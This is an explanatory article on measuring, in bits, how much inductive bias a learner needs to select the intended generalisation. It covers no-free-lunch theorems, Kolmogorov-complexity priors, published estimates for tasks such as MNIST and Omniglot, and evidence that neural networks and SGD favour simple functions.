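# Inductive bias and the information needed to select intended generalisation

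## What does it mean to count the bits needed to select a generalisation?

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. The term comes from machine learning, where a learner is a program that takes in examples and produces a rule, or model, that also gives answers for inputs outside those examples. Training examples almost never determine what the rule should do on every input. The behaviour developers want on the remaining inputs is the intended generalisation, and different behaviours that fit the training data about as well are rival generalisations. Because the data don't determine which of these the learner adopts, inductive bias must, and the amount a task requires can be measured in bits, the unit of information theory.

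*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of a learner that predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind tasty or not tasty, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Suppose the training data cover the six kinds that are not both hot and bright, and all six are labelled "not tasty". One rule that fits the data is that no bowl is tasty. Another is that a bowl is tasty exactly when it is hot and bright. These rules disagree on both of the remaining kinds. Suppose the developers intend the hot-and-bright rule.

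The 256 rules form the hypothesis space, the set of rules or models under consideration. A reference distribution gives each rule a probability before we count the extra information. Here, each gets 1/256. The intended region is the set of models whose behaviour matches the intended behaviour within a stated error tolerance. If no errors are allowed, it contains a single rule.

A bit is one halving of the possibilities. Picking one rule out of 256 equally likely ones takes eight halvings. Each training label rules out half of the rules still standing, so six labels bring 256 down to 4, and two halvings remain. In general:

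**missing bits = −log₂ P(intended region | fits the training data)**

The probability on the right is the chance that a model drawn from the reference distribution lies in the intended region, given that it fits the training data. A chance of 1/4 means 2 missing bits, a chance of 1/1,024 means 10, and certainty means none.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this quantity as "inductive bias complexity" in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*. Their definition has separate error thresholds for the training and test inputs, which may come from different distributions. They contrast it with the older notion of sample complexity, the number of examples a given kind of model needs. Inductive bias complexity instead measures how much the choice of model must contribute when the examples are fixed. They measure error against the true function for a task. If error is instead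 measured against the behaviour the developers want, the same formula gives the number of bits needed to select the intended generalisation.

### What the number depends on

Small changes to the oatmeal case move the answer a good deal, even though the six labels and the intended rule stay the same.

| Set-up | Share of fitting models in the intended region | Missing bits |
|---|---|---|
| 256 equally likely rules, no errors allowed, all eight bowls count | 1/4 | 2 |
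| Same, but one wrong answer is acceptable | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Same as the top row, but nobody ever serves a reeking bowl | 1/2 | 1 |
| Same as the top row, but "no bowl is tasty" has 13 times the weight of any other rule | 1/16 | 4 |
| Only nine equally likely rules: "never tasty", or "tasty exactly when every feature on some list is present" (the features being hot, bright and reeking) | 1/3 | 1.58 |

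Tolerance for error matters more as the number of unsettled inputs grows. Suppose the training data leave 1,000 yes/no questions open, with every pattern of answers equally likely. Matching all the intended answers takes 1,000 bits. Matching at least 90% of them takes about 535, so allowing a tenth of the answers to be wrong reduces the number of bits by nearly half. Matching at least half of them takes less than one bit, because random guessing does that about half the time.

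The reference distribution is the easiest of these choices to overlook. In their 2023 definition, Boopathy and colleagues assume a uniform distribution over hypotheses, and note that one can generally arrange this by changing how the hypotheses are parameterised. This moves the choice into the parameterisation but does not remove it. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) includes the distribution explicitly in the formula. It can be a broad mathematical family of functions, or the networks produced by training the same architecture many times from different random starting points. In the latter case, the count covers only the information needed beyond the network's own inductive bias. For recognising handwritten digits, the paper's estimate is 2,568 bits under one hypothesis space and 37.6 under another, so a figure in bits means very little without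 its reference distribution.

### Why data alone never suffice

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, makes the need for an inductive bias precise. If we weight all possible targets equally and count errors only on inputs outside the training data, every learner has the same average error. In the oatmeal case, whatever a learner predicts for the two unseen bowls, one of the four surviving rules agrees with it on both bowls, two agree on one, and one agrees on neither, so its average error is one half. This is true whether the learner extends the pattern in its data or reverses it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that a learner does well to the extent that its inductive bias is aligned with the distribution of problems it actually meets.

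How worrying this is depends on the equal weighting of targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that a uniform average over targets amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because it makes each unseen label a coin flip no matter how many examples the learner has seen. They note that Wolpert argued in 1996 for giving the uniform case a preferred status. In the 2020 paper, Wolpert calls it a tool for proving results and denies that the theorems advocate it as a description of the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging, which is that every learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. Counting bits requires only this weaker statement. A learner must have some inductive bias, and the open question is whether that bias favours the intended region.

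There is also evidence that real problems are very unlike uniform draws. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that fewer than one random string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real tabular and image datasets, and most compressed far more than random labels could. A learner that favours compressible rules therefore has an advantage on the problems people actually pose. Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks favour such rules, and separate evidence bears on that claim.

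### Description length and the prior 2^−K

"Compressible" needs a definition, and the definition turns out to be another way of choosing a reference distribution.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a race between eight horses. The favourite wins half the time, the next horse a quarter, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and each of the four outsiders wins one race in 64. To report many winners in as few binary digits as possible, one should give a horse with probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) digits, so the favourite gets one digit and each outsider gets six. The average report is then 2 bits long, against 3 for a code with codewords of equal length. Conversely, in any code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the quantities 2^−length add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so we can treat them as probabilities. A language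 of this kind for writing down rules therefore assigns probability 2^−L to a rule whose description is L bits long.

Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a general-purpose programming language, that outputs x. The matching reference distribution, which statisticians call a prior when they hold it before seeing data, gives x a probability of about 2^−K(x). If we generate programs by flipping coins, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so outputs with short programs come up often. Many longer programs may also output x, but *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates a theorem that the total probability of all programs that output x is still 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor. No procedure computes K in general, so researchers compress the object and report an upper bound, or they work in a language small enough to search.

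K also depends on the language, which is a serious problem for this subject, but the invariance theorem limits the difference between languages. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof. Putting an interpreter for language A in front of a program written in A lets it run on a machine built for language B. Every description therefore grows by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every object. They quote Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically the same in any of them.

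A constant of hundreds of bits is negligible compared with the length of a novel, but large compared with the difference in length between two rules. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and matters most for short strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows that a language can even be rigged to make a favoured string simple. It describes a machine that copies an ordinary one, except that a single very short program triggers a chosen long one. Since the constant bounds the change for each rule separately, the gap between two rules can shift by up to twice the constant. If two languages can differ by 100 bits on any given rule, a rule that is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language may well be ten bits longer in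 the other. Whether the intended rule is the simpler one therefore depends partly on the language.

Some proofs that use the short-program prior to show that certain learners beat others have been presented as refutations of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert argues that they assume a particular distribution and derive its consequences, which is consistent with the theorem. That seems right. The case for the prior has to rest on evidence that real problems and learners resemble it when program length is measured in a specified language.

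Under such a prior, the absolute length of the intended rule drops out of the formula. Suppose the intended rule takes 510 bits to write down and the only rival that fits the data takes 500. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 against the intended rule, and the number of missing bits is 10. The number would also be 10 if the intended rule had 1,023 rivals of the same length as itself. Bits can be missing because one rival is simpler or because many rivals are equally simple.

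### Ten bits behind

How much data does it take to close a gap of ten bits when the intended rule has one rival? In this example, the reference distribution gives the intended rule odds of 1 to 1,024, the intended region contains only that rule, and the labels in the data are right 90% of the time. An idealised learner follows the rules of probability exactly.

A discriminating example is one on which the intended rule and the rival give different answers. When its label is correct, the intended rule had given that label a probability of 0.9 and the rival had given it 0.1. The odds shift by a factor of 9 toward the intended rule, which is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. When the label is wrong, they shift by the same amount the other way. The average gain per discriminating example is

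0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits,

and 10 / 2.54 is a little under four. So about four discriminating examples are enough.

A single yes/no label can carry more than one bit, because the one-bit limit applies only to the average under the receiver's expectations. This learner started out nearly certain of the rival's answer, so a label that contradicts it is very surprising and therefore shifts the odds a lot.

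"Enough" means enough to close the gap on average. With four examples, the intended rule is ahead only if all four labels are correct, which happens about 66% of the time. With eight, it is ahead about 96% of the time. The number needed also depends heavily on label noise. Two discriminating examples close the gap if labels are right 99% of the time, but it takes about 85 if they are right 60% of the time.

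An example on which the rules agree provides no information, because both rules give its label the same probability. The odds are multiplied by 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. If one example in 1,000 discriminates between the rules, the learner therefore needs about 4,000 examples to get the four discriminating ones it needs. For the same reason, only label accuracy on the discriminating examples matters. A dataset could have 99.9% of its labels right and still push the learner toward the rival rule, if the wrong 0.1% are the labels of the discriminating examples.

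The number of missing bits does not determine how many examples the learner needs, because that also depends on how the rivals disagree. The following cases all start with ten missing bits and have perfect labels. With the earlier 1,023 rivals of equal length, ten examples are enough if each eliminates half of the remaining rules, but the learner needs 1,023 examples if each eliminates only one rival. With a single rival that is ten bits shorter than the intended rule, one example that eliminates it is enough.

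### Dataset size, discriminating information and rule length

People easily confuse three quantities here, since all of them come in bits. The single-rival case with noisy labels keeps them apart.

The size of the dataset is the number of bits needed to store it. For 4,000 yes/no labels, that is 4,000 bits without compression, not counting the inputs. Only four of the labels help distinguish the intended rule from its rival, and together they provide about 10 bits of information for doing so. The intended rule has a description length of 510 bits. This could have been 50,000 bits without changing anything else, provided the rival's description length rose by the same amount.

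Goldblum and colleagues give a way to measure all of this on one scale. A set of labels can be sent as a model plus the corrections needed to recover the labels from its predictions. The total length is the number of bits in both parts, give or take a small overhead. With labels that are right 90% of the time, the intended rule needs about 1,876 bits of corrections for the 4,000 labels, and the rival needs about 1,886 because it does badly on the four discriminating ones. Adding the descriptions of the rules brings both totals to roughly 2,386 bits. The dataset is therefore only just large enough to offset the intended rule's longer description, although it is hundreds of times larger than the difference of about 10 bits between the two descriptions.

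Reworking the same dataset does not help either. Bédard proves the general result, known as the data processing inequality, that no processing of a dataset, deterministic or random, can increase the mutual information between the dataset and whatever produced it. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Duplicating the 4,000 examples, paraphrasing them or filtering them by a fixed recipe therefore leaves at most the same ten bits about which rule the developers meant. Further bits have to come from outside the dataset, either from new labels on inputs where the rules differ or from a learner whose inductive bias already favours the intended rule.

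## How many bits have been measured on real tasks?

Researchers have estimated the missing bits for a few real tasks. Their estimates range from 1 bit to more than 10^145 bits, mostly because the reference distributions differ.

The least informative reference distribution makes every function from inputs to outputs equally likely, as in the oatmeal example. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that, in general, with n possible inputs and k possible answers to each, k^(n−m) functions still fit after m training examples. Matching all the unseen answers therefore takes (n − m) × log₂ k bits.

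### Four-digit addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply this kind of count to addition in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an AI Optimists essay that argues against predicting what training will produce by counting the possibilities. They use an example from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), in which Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained neural networks to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Belrose and Pope say the training set had 992 problems.

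Picking one answer out of 19,999 takes log₂ 19,999 = 14.29 bits. Writing down the answers to all 100 million problems would take 1.43 billion bits, or about 179 megabytes. The training set provides about 14,200 of those bits, or roughly 0.001%. If the intended region contains only exact addition, about 1.4 billion bits are missing.

Even with a much looser tolerance, selecting the intended region takes about 0.6 billion bits. Suppose the region contains every function that gets at least half of the unseen problems right. Fixing half of the answers takes 14.29 / 2 = 7.14 bits per unseen problem, but any half will do, which saves about 1 bit per problem. That leaves 6.14 bits for each of 100 million problems.

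Belrose and Pope report that the trained networks generalise to unseen problems. They don't give the accuracy, but getting even 1% of the unseen answers right would take about 6 million bits. If training picked uniformly among the functions that fit the training data, networks would practically never generalise. The architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm must therefore supply those bits.

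The figure of 1.4 billion bits depends on the uniform distribution as much as on addition. In Python, "lambda a,b:a+b" defines the sum of two numbers in 14 characters, or 15 with an end marker. At 8 bits per character, that is 120 bits. The short-program prior from the previous section therefore gives the addition rule an initial probability of at least 2^−120. Training data can only raise this probability, because the rule fits every example. So at most 120 bits are missing under this prior, for the same task and the same 992 examples.

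With a different reference distribution, one example can also determine more than the answer to its own input. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes a learner with eight equally likely hypotheses about how to do a task. One well-chosen example rules out seven of them, which provides 3 bits about the whole rule.

### An upper bound for image recognition

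Images vary continuously, so they need a different starting point. In a talk on the 2023 work by Boopathy and colleagues, Akhilan Boopathy explained that the required information would be infinite for almost any problem if the hypothesis space contained every function, even ones that jump at a single point.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore exclude functions that fluctuate over distances shorter than the smallest gap between examples of different classes. Each remaining function is a sum of finitely many waves, so a finite list of coefficients specifies it. The training examples constrain some of these coefficients and leave the rest free.

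Under some smoothness assumptions, the authors prove that a function that fits the training data also meets the error target on the test data if its coefficients are close enough to those of the true function. How close they must be depends on the error target and on how far the test inputs are from the training inputs. The share of fitting functions whose coefficients are this close is a lower limit on the probability of generalising well, so its negative logarithm is an upper limit on the missing bits. This upper limit is roughly the number of free coefficients times the bits of precision each one needs.

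For MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the paper reports 1.09 × 10^16 bits at an error target of 0.1%. The formula reproduces this figure, giving about 5.5 × 10^14 free coefficients at about 20 bits each. The product matches only with base-2 logarithms, which confirms that the unit is bits. Getting from the theorem to a number takes several approximations, and the estimates are meant to capture trends, not precise values.

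The main trend is that the bound grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. If a function needs a separate output for every cell of a grid with ten divisions per dimension, it needs 10 outputs in one dimension, 100 in two and 10^14 in 14 dimensions, the paper's estimate for MNIST. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has an estimated 27 dimensions and a bound of about 3 × 10^32 bits. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has an estimated 48 dimensions. Its bound is 3.55 × 10^41 bits in one appendix and 2.48 × 10^43 in another.

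These figures depend far more on the hypothesis space than on the rule to be learned, as some of the paper's own variations make clear:

- If the correct output for every ImageNet picture were zero, the bound would still be 3.55 × 10^41 bits, provided that the hypothesis space and error target stayed the same. It would also be the same for a random function from the space.
- If the authors instead built the hypothesis space to suit the all-zero task, it would contain only one function, and no bits would be missing.
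- Recognising two MNIST digits at once has a bound of at least 10^26 bits, although a program could do it by running a single-digit recogniser twice. The hypothesis space gives no preference to functions that treat the two digits separately.

The target error rate has little effect on the bound. Raising it tenfold for MNIST lowers the bound from 1.09 × 10^16 to 9.03 × 10^15 bits, because each coefficient then needs only 3.3 fewer bits. The paper also uses each model's actual error rate as the target to estimate how many bits that model contributes. On ImageNet, the estimate for a linear classifier, a very weak model for photographs, is 84% of the estimate for the best network compared.

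### Estimates from trained models

In 2024, Boopathy and colleagues replaced the bound with an estimate from samples:

1. Draw many models that fit the training data.
2. Measure each model's mean squared error on a test set.
3. Fit a curve to the distribution of these errors. The authors use a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution, which has three adjustable parameters.
4. Find the probability that this curve gives to errors at or below the target, and take its negative logarithm.

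They used two reference distributions. For the first, they trained the same fully connected network 100 times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. For the second, they drew 100,000 functions from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) conditioned on the training data. A formula called a kernel determines how closely a function's outputs for two inputs are related, based on the distance between the inputs.

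Two of the four tasks use the image datasets above. In the Omniglot task, the model sees five handwritten characters from different alphabets and must decide which one matches a sixth image. In the inverted pendulum task, it must calculate the force that keeps a pole balanced.

| Task | Error target | Missing bits, earlier upper bound | Missing bits, kernel space | Missing bits, trained networks |
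|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.001 | 4.41 × 10^9 | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 0.1% | 1.48 × 10^16 | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 3.43 × 10^32 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 1% | 1.79 × 10^145 | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The bounds in the third column do not all match the other two columns. The 2023 version of Omniglot had 20 characters to choose from, the pendulum task was somewhat different, and the 2023 paper gave 1.09 × 10^16 for MNIST. These discrepancies are tiny compared with the gaps between the columns.

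Taken at face value, the 37.6 bits in the last column mean that about one trained network in 200 billion would meet the MNIST target. The trained networks supply an estimated 2,530 or so more bits than the kernel for MNIST, about 2,340 more for CIFAR-10 and about 930 more for Omniglot, based on the difference between the last two columns.

The task stays the same, and most of the fall from 10^16 to 37.6 comes from choosing a finite network at all. The network used for MNIST in this experiment has about 2.8 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, it has at most 2^(89 million) possible settings. If all the settings are equally likely and at least one both fits the training data and meets the target, no more than 89 million bits can be missing, even before we consider which settings training tends to find.

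### How far to trust the estimates

The 2024 paper labels its results as bits but writes "log" without a base, and its formula for the tail of the curve uses powers of e. If the logarithms are natural, the figures are in nats, and we need to multiply them by 1.44 to get bits. MNIST would then need 54 bits relative to trained networks. The ratios between the kernel and network figures would stay the same.

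A more serious problem is that almost all of the estimates lie outside the range of the samples. With 100 networks, one can directly observe events as rare as about 1 in 100, or 6.6 bits. With 100,000 kernel draws, the limit is about 16.6 bits. Only the pendulum's estimate of 1.0 bits falls within these limits. Every other estimate depends on the fitted curve staying accurate far beyond the best sampled model.

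The curve has some justification. The paper derives its general shape for models whose outputs are linear in their parameters, which include the kernel functions, and shows that it closely fits the errors of the sampled functions. But a deep network's outputs are not linear in its weights, and a good fit in the middle of a distribution is weak evidence about its extreme tail. The paper also proves a limit on the estimation error. That limit includes a term for any mismatch between the curve and the true distribution, so it can't rule out a large error in the tail.

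The choice of tolerance affects these estimates much more than it affected the 2023 bound. On MNIST, the estimate falls from 37.6 bits to 7.7 when the target is the error rate of MCDNN, a strong network from 2012. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 327.3 bits to 7.2 when the target is DenseNet's error rate, and to zero when the target is the error rate of AlexNet, an older network. An estimate of zero would mean that the plain networks in the sample outperform AlexNet.

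That last result is hard to believe, since plain fully connected networks are usually much worse at recognising photographs. The explanation may be that the paper converts accuracy into mean squared error by subtracting the accuracy from one. A model that gives each of ten classes a score of 0.1 is only guessing, but its squared error averaged over the classes is 0.09, which the conversion would treat as 91% accuracy. The targets in the table are therefore safer to read as squared errors than as shares of wrong answers.

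The kernel is probably also a very weak learner on images. Its formula sets the correlation between two outputs to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. According to the 2023 paper, the closest two MNIST images from different classes are 2.4 units apart, and the closest two in CIFAR-10 are 2.8 apart. If the 2024 experiments used the same pixel scale, the correlations for these pairs are only about 0.06 and 0.02, and they are lower still for most pairs, which are farther apart. A typical kernel function would then give nearly unrelated outputs to different images. This would help explain why the kernel figures for the three image tasks are within about 11% of one another. It would also mean that the 2,530-bit advantage on MNIST is over something close to random guessing.

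### Test sets that resemble the training data

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the test images come from the same source as the training images, so these estimates don't measure the information needed to choose between rules that differ only in new conditions. For example, MNIST digits are centred in both sets. A network that recognises a digit anywhere in the picture and one that relies on the centring can both meet the target. The 37.6 bits measure the information needed to find a network that meets the target, whichever of these rules it uses.

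Developers who want a network that also reads off-centre digits need further bits to select it from the networks that meet the ordinary target. If one in 1,000 of those networks also reads off-centre digits, another 10 bits are needed, for a total of 47.6. Nobody has measured this second amount for the tasks in the table, although the definition allows for it.

Omniglot is a partial exception, since its test characters come from alphabets that do not appear in the training set. It is also the task on which trained networks have the smallest proportional advantage over the kernel, at 2,857 bits to 1,925.6. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the task itself. The model has to match the sixth image to one of the other five, whatever the characters are, and nothing in a plain network favours functions that make such comparisons. The small advantage would also be expected if ordinary test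 sets overstate how much a network's inductive bias helps in new conditions, but Omniglot is weak evidence for that because it differs from the other tasks in several ways at once.

The 2024 figures appear to be the most recent estimates in bits. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead ask what form the inductive bias has. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to favour some solutions even though its explicit objective does not reward them. When training ends at weights that do not minimise the training error, the authors look for a penalty that would make those weights optimal by fitting one whose slope cancels the remaining slope of the training error.

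The method recovers penalties that the researchers deliberately added. It also recovers the penalty on large weights that theory predicts when training stops early, and it can describe the effect of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Rudoler and colleagues point out that a single number, like the one Boopathy and colleagues calculate, can't be used to test competing explanations of how the bias arises. Their own method gives the strength of a penalty. Converting that strength into missing bits would still require choosing a probability distribution over weights and calculating how much of it falls in the intended region.

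## Why do neural networks favour simple functions, and how strongly?

A neural network computes its answers using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, but some behaviours come from vastly more settings than others, so randomly chosen parameters produce them far more often. One group of researchers argues that this imbalance is the main source of the bits that trained networks supply.

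A single unit with two yes/no inputs can show the effect. The unit multiplies each input (1 for on, 0 for off) by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose we draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

| What the unit computes | What the weights must satisfy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never yes | Both negative | 1/4 |
| Yes if either input is on | Both positive | 1/4 |
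| Yes if the first input is on | First positive, second negative, first larger in size | 1/8 |
| Yes if only the first input is on | First positive, second negative, second larger in size | 1/8 |

The last two rows each have a mirror image for the second input, which accounts for the remaining 1/4. "Never yes" is common because it doesn't matter which weight is larger. Each extra condition on the weights halves the share of settings that qualify, which adds one bit to the information needed to select the function.

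The advantage grows quickly with the number of inputs. In the *Supplementary Information* to a 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite a proof that a unit of this kind is equally likely to give any possible number of "yes" answers. With seven inputs there are 128 input patterns, and the pattern with everything off always gets a "no", so the number of "yes" answers runs from 0 to 127. "Never yes" therefore has probability 1/128, which corresponds to 7 bits. If all 2^128 functions of seven inputs were equally likely, "never yes" would take 128 bits.

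### The bound on a function's probability

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, extended this reasoning to deep networks. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function that the network then computes. Together with a distribution over parameters, it gives every function f a probability P(f), which serves as the reference distribution here. They apply a general result about input-output maps:

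**P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)**

K(f) is the complexity of the function, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The bound rests on the same idea as the horse-race code in the first section, which gives more likely outcomes shorter codewords. Anyone with a description of the network can work out the probability of every function and build such a code. A function with probability 1/1,024 therefore has a description of about 10 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the network. So a function that comes up often must have a short description if the network itself is simple to describe.

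The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a function with a short description may still be rare. The bound also doesn't prove that a network is biased at all. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that any bias must take the form the bound describes, and that functions drawn at random usually have probabilities close to the limit.

In practice K is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. For functions of seven inputs, the researchers write the 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and apply a Lempel-Ziv measure, which scans the string from left to right and counts the new chunks. They also tried the length of the shortest logical expression and measures of how easily the answer changes when an input changes. All these measures correlate with probability and with one another, but they differ in which regularities they detect.

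Parity, the function that outputs "yes" when an odd number of inputs are on, can be written as a one-line program. Yet it is as sensitive as a function can be, because changing any single input always changes the output. The *Supplementary Information* reports that random networks produce functions that are much less sensitive than average. Parity is therefore probably rare among random networks, so "simple" in the bound cannot mean "has a short program in a language like Python".

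### What random networks compute

To measure P(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of its parameters and counted how often each function appeared. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities closely followed a curve with no adjustable constants:

P(function of rank r) = 1 / (88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128.

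The most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, or 6.5 bits, and the thousandth most common takes about 16.4 bits. If the curve holds for even the rarest functions, probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. That range is an extrapolation, because 10 billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 1 in 10 billion.

A random network is still not likely to compute a simple function. On this curve, the million or so most common functions share about 16% of the probability. That is far more than the 2^−108 they would have under a uniform distribution, but it leaves 84% for the other functions. Each simple function is much more probable than each complex one, but there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has probability 2^−K, the two factors cancel and a random network is about equally likely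 to have any level of complexity. The training data then narrow the choice of function.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cancellation lets large networks generalise. If the probability of a function fell only as 2^−αK, with α below 1, complex functions would dominate because there are so many more of them. An idealised calculation shows roughly how much data learning would then need. Suppose the target function takes 20 bits to describe, there are 2^K functions at each level K from 0 to 127, and each wrong function matches each training label with probability one half. The table gives the number of labels after which only one bit is missing, with no errors allowed on any of the 128 inputs.

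| Strength of the bias, α | Labels needed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0 (all functions equally likely) | 128 |

Real networks would need more information than this to match the target exactly, because functions that differ from it on only one or two inputs are hard to rule out. But the calculation shows why a bias that is slightly too weak can greatly increase the information needed.

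### Weakening the bias

Earlier evidence that simplicity bias causes good generalisation was correlational. Networks favoured simple functions and generalised well, but something else about them could have caused the good generalisation. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues changed the strength of the bias and observed the effect on generalisation.

They used networks of ten layers whose units apply the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve. When the random starting weights are widely spread, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which physicists call a chaotic regime. The simplicity bias is weaker in this regime, and in the limit of infinite depth it disappears, so that every function is equally likely. They mainly compared networks whose starting weights had standard deviations of 1 and 8, before scaling for layer width.

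The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points:

- On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors.
- On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.
- A learner that picked uniformly among the fitting functions did no better than chance on any target.

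Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average probability, an advantage of 83 bits. But complex functions were so numerous that these networks still typically settled on functions more complex than the target. For the networks with the stronger bias, the function they reached most often was typically simpler than the target. A strong simplicity bias can therefore supply most of the missing bits and still miss the intended rule by a little, usually in the same direction.

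The team also capped complexity, discarding every function above the limit. The uniform learner's error rose steadily as they raised the cap, but the strongly biased network's error barely changed once the cap was above the target's complexity. In effect, the bias restricts the hypothesis space while leaving complex functions available when the data require them.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and proposed a title limited to such networks. Mingard and colleagues replied that the small network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily be made to overfit, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks give very similar results. This answers the complaint about width fairly well but doesn't address the size of the input space. That remains the bigger limitation in applying the results to networks that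 people use, since a language model has far too many possible inputs to list.

The paper also includes larger tests, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Deeper tanh networks and starting weights drawn from a wider range both led to more errors, as in the small system. Complexity was measured in these tests by how many images lie close to a change in the network's answer. The full prediction could not be calculated for these datasets, so the evidence for the same mechanism is that the trends are similar.

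### Does training sample from this distribution?

Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The probabilities above come from drawing parameters at random, so they matter for real training only if SGD reaches functions in roughly the same proportions.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares two probabilities for each function that makes no errors on the training set. The first is the probability that SGD ends at that function from a random starting point. The second is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that random parameters produce that function, given that they fit the training data. If the two agree, the bias towards simple functions is already present before training begins.

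In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned from 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 possible functions. They trained the network a million times and drew a million samples from a Gaussian process that approximates the Bayesian posterior for a very wide network.

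The SGD and Bayesian samples matched closely. Functions that appeared in both accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. For the common functions, the probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

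A factor of ten is 3.3 bits, which is tiny next to the 100 bits needed to pick one function uniformly, so the random-parameter distribution explains most of why the network generalises at all. The factor matters more when two candidate rules have similar probabilities. If the intended rule is two bits less probable than a competing rule under the Bayesian posterior, a discrepancy of this size could make it the more probable one, and the choice of optimiser might determine which rule the network learns.

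Mingard and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for this behaviour of SGD. If the region of parameters for one function is many orders of magnitude larger than the region for another, a search from a random starting point is much more likely to run into the larger one first. They present this as a heuristic argument. An exact match between SGD and the posterior would require special conditions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like a known method for sampling from the posterior if the randomness in its steps stayed constant and were equal in every direction. In real training, the randomness is neither constant nor equal in every direction.

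The geometric argument also predicts that the match gets worse when the regions are closer in size, and it does. When the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, the average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. The functions common to both samples covered 99.3% of the Bayesian draws but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. Some of the drop in overlap would occur even if both samples came from the same distribution, because two samples overlap less when the probability is spread over many functions, but the gap in error rates is harder to explain this way.

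Training settings also affect how well a network generalises. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, and the usual loss for classification, the average error on the MNIST task rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the training steps four times larger lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With a squared-error loss, larger batches lowered the error. Mingard and colleagues treat these as second-order effects because they change the error by only a percentage point or two in a network that already generalises.

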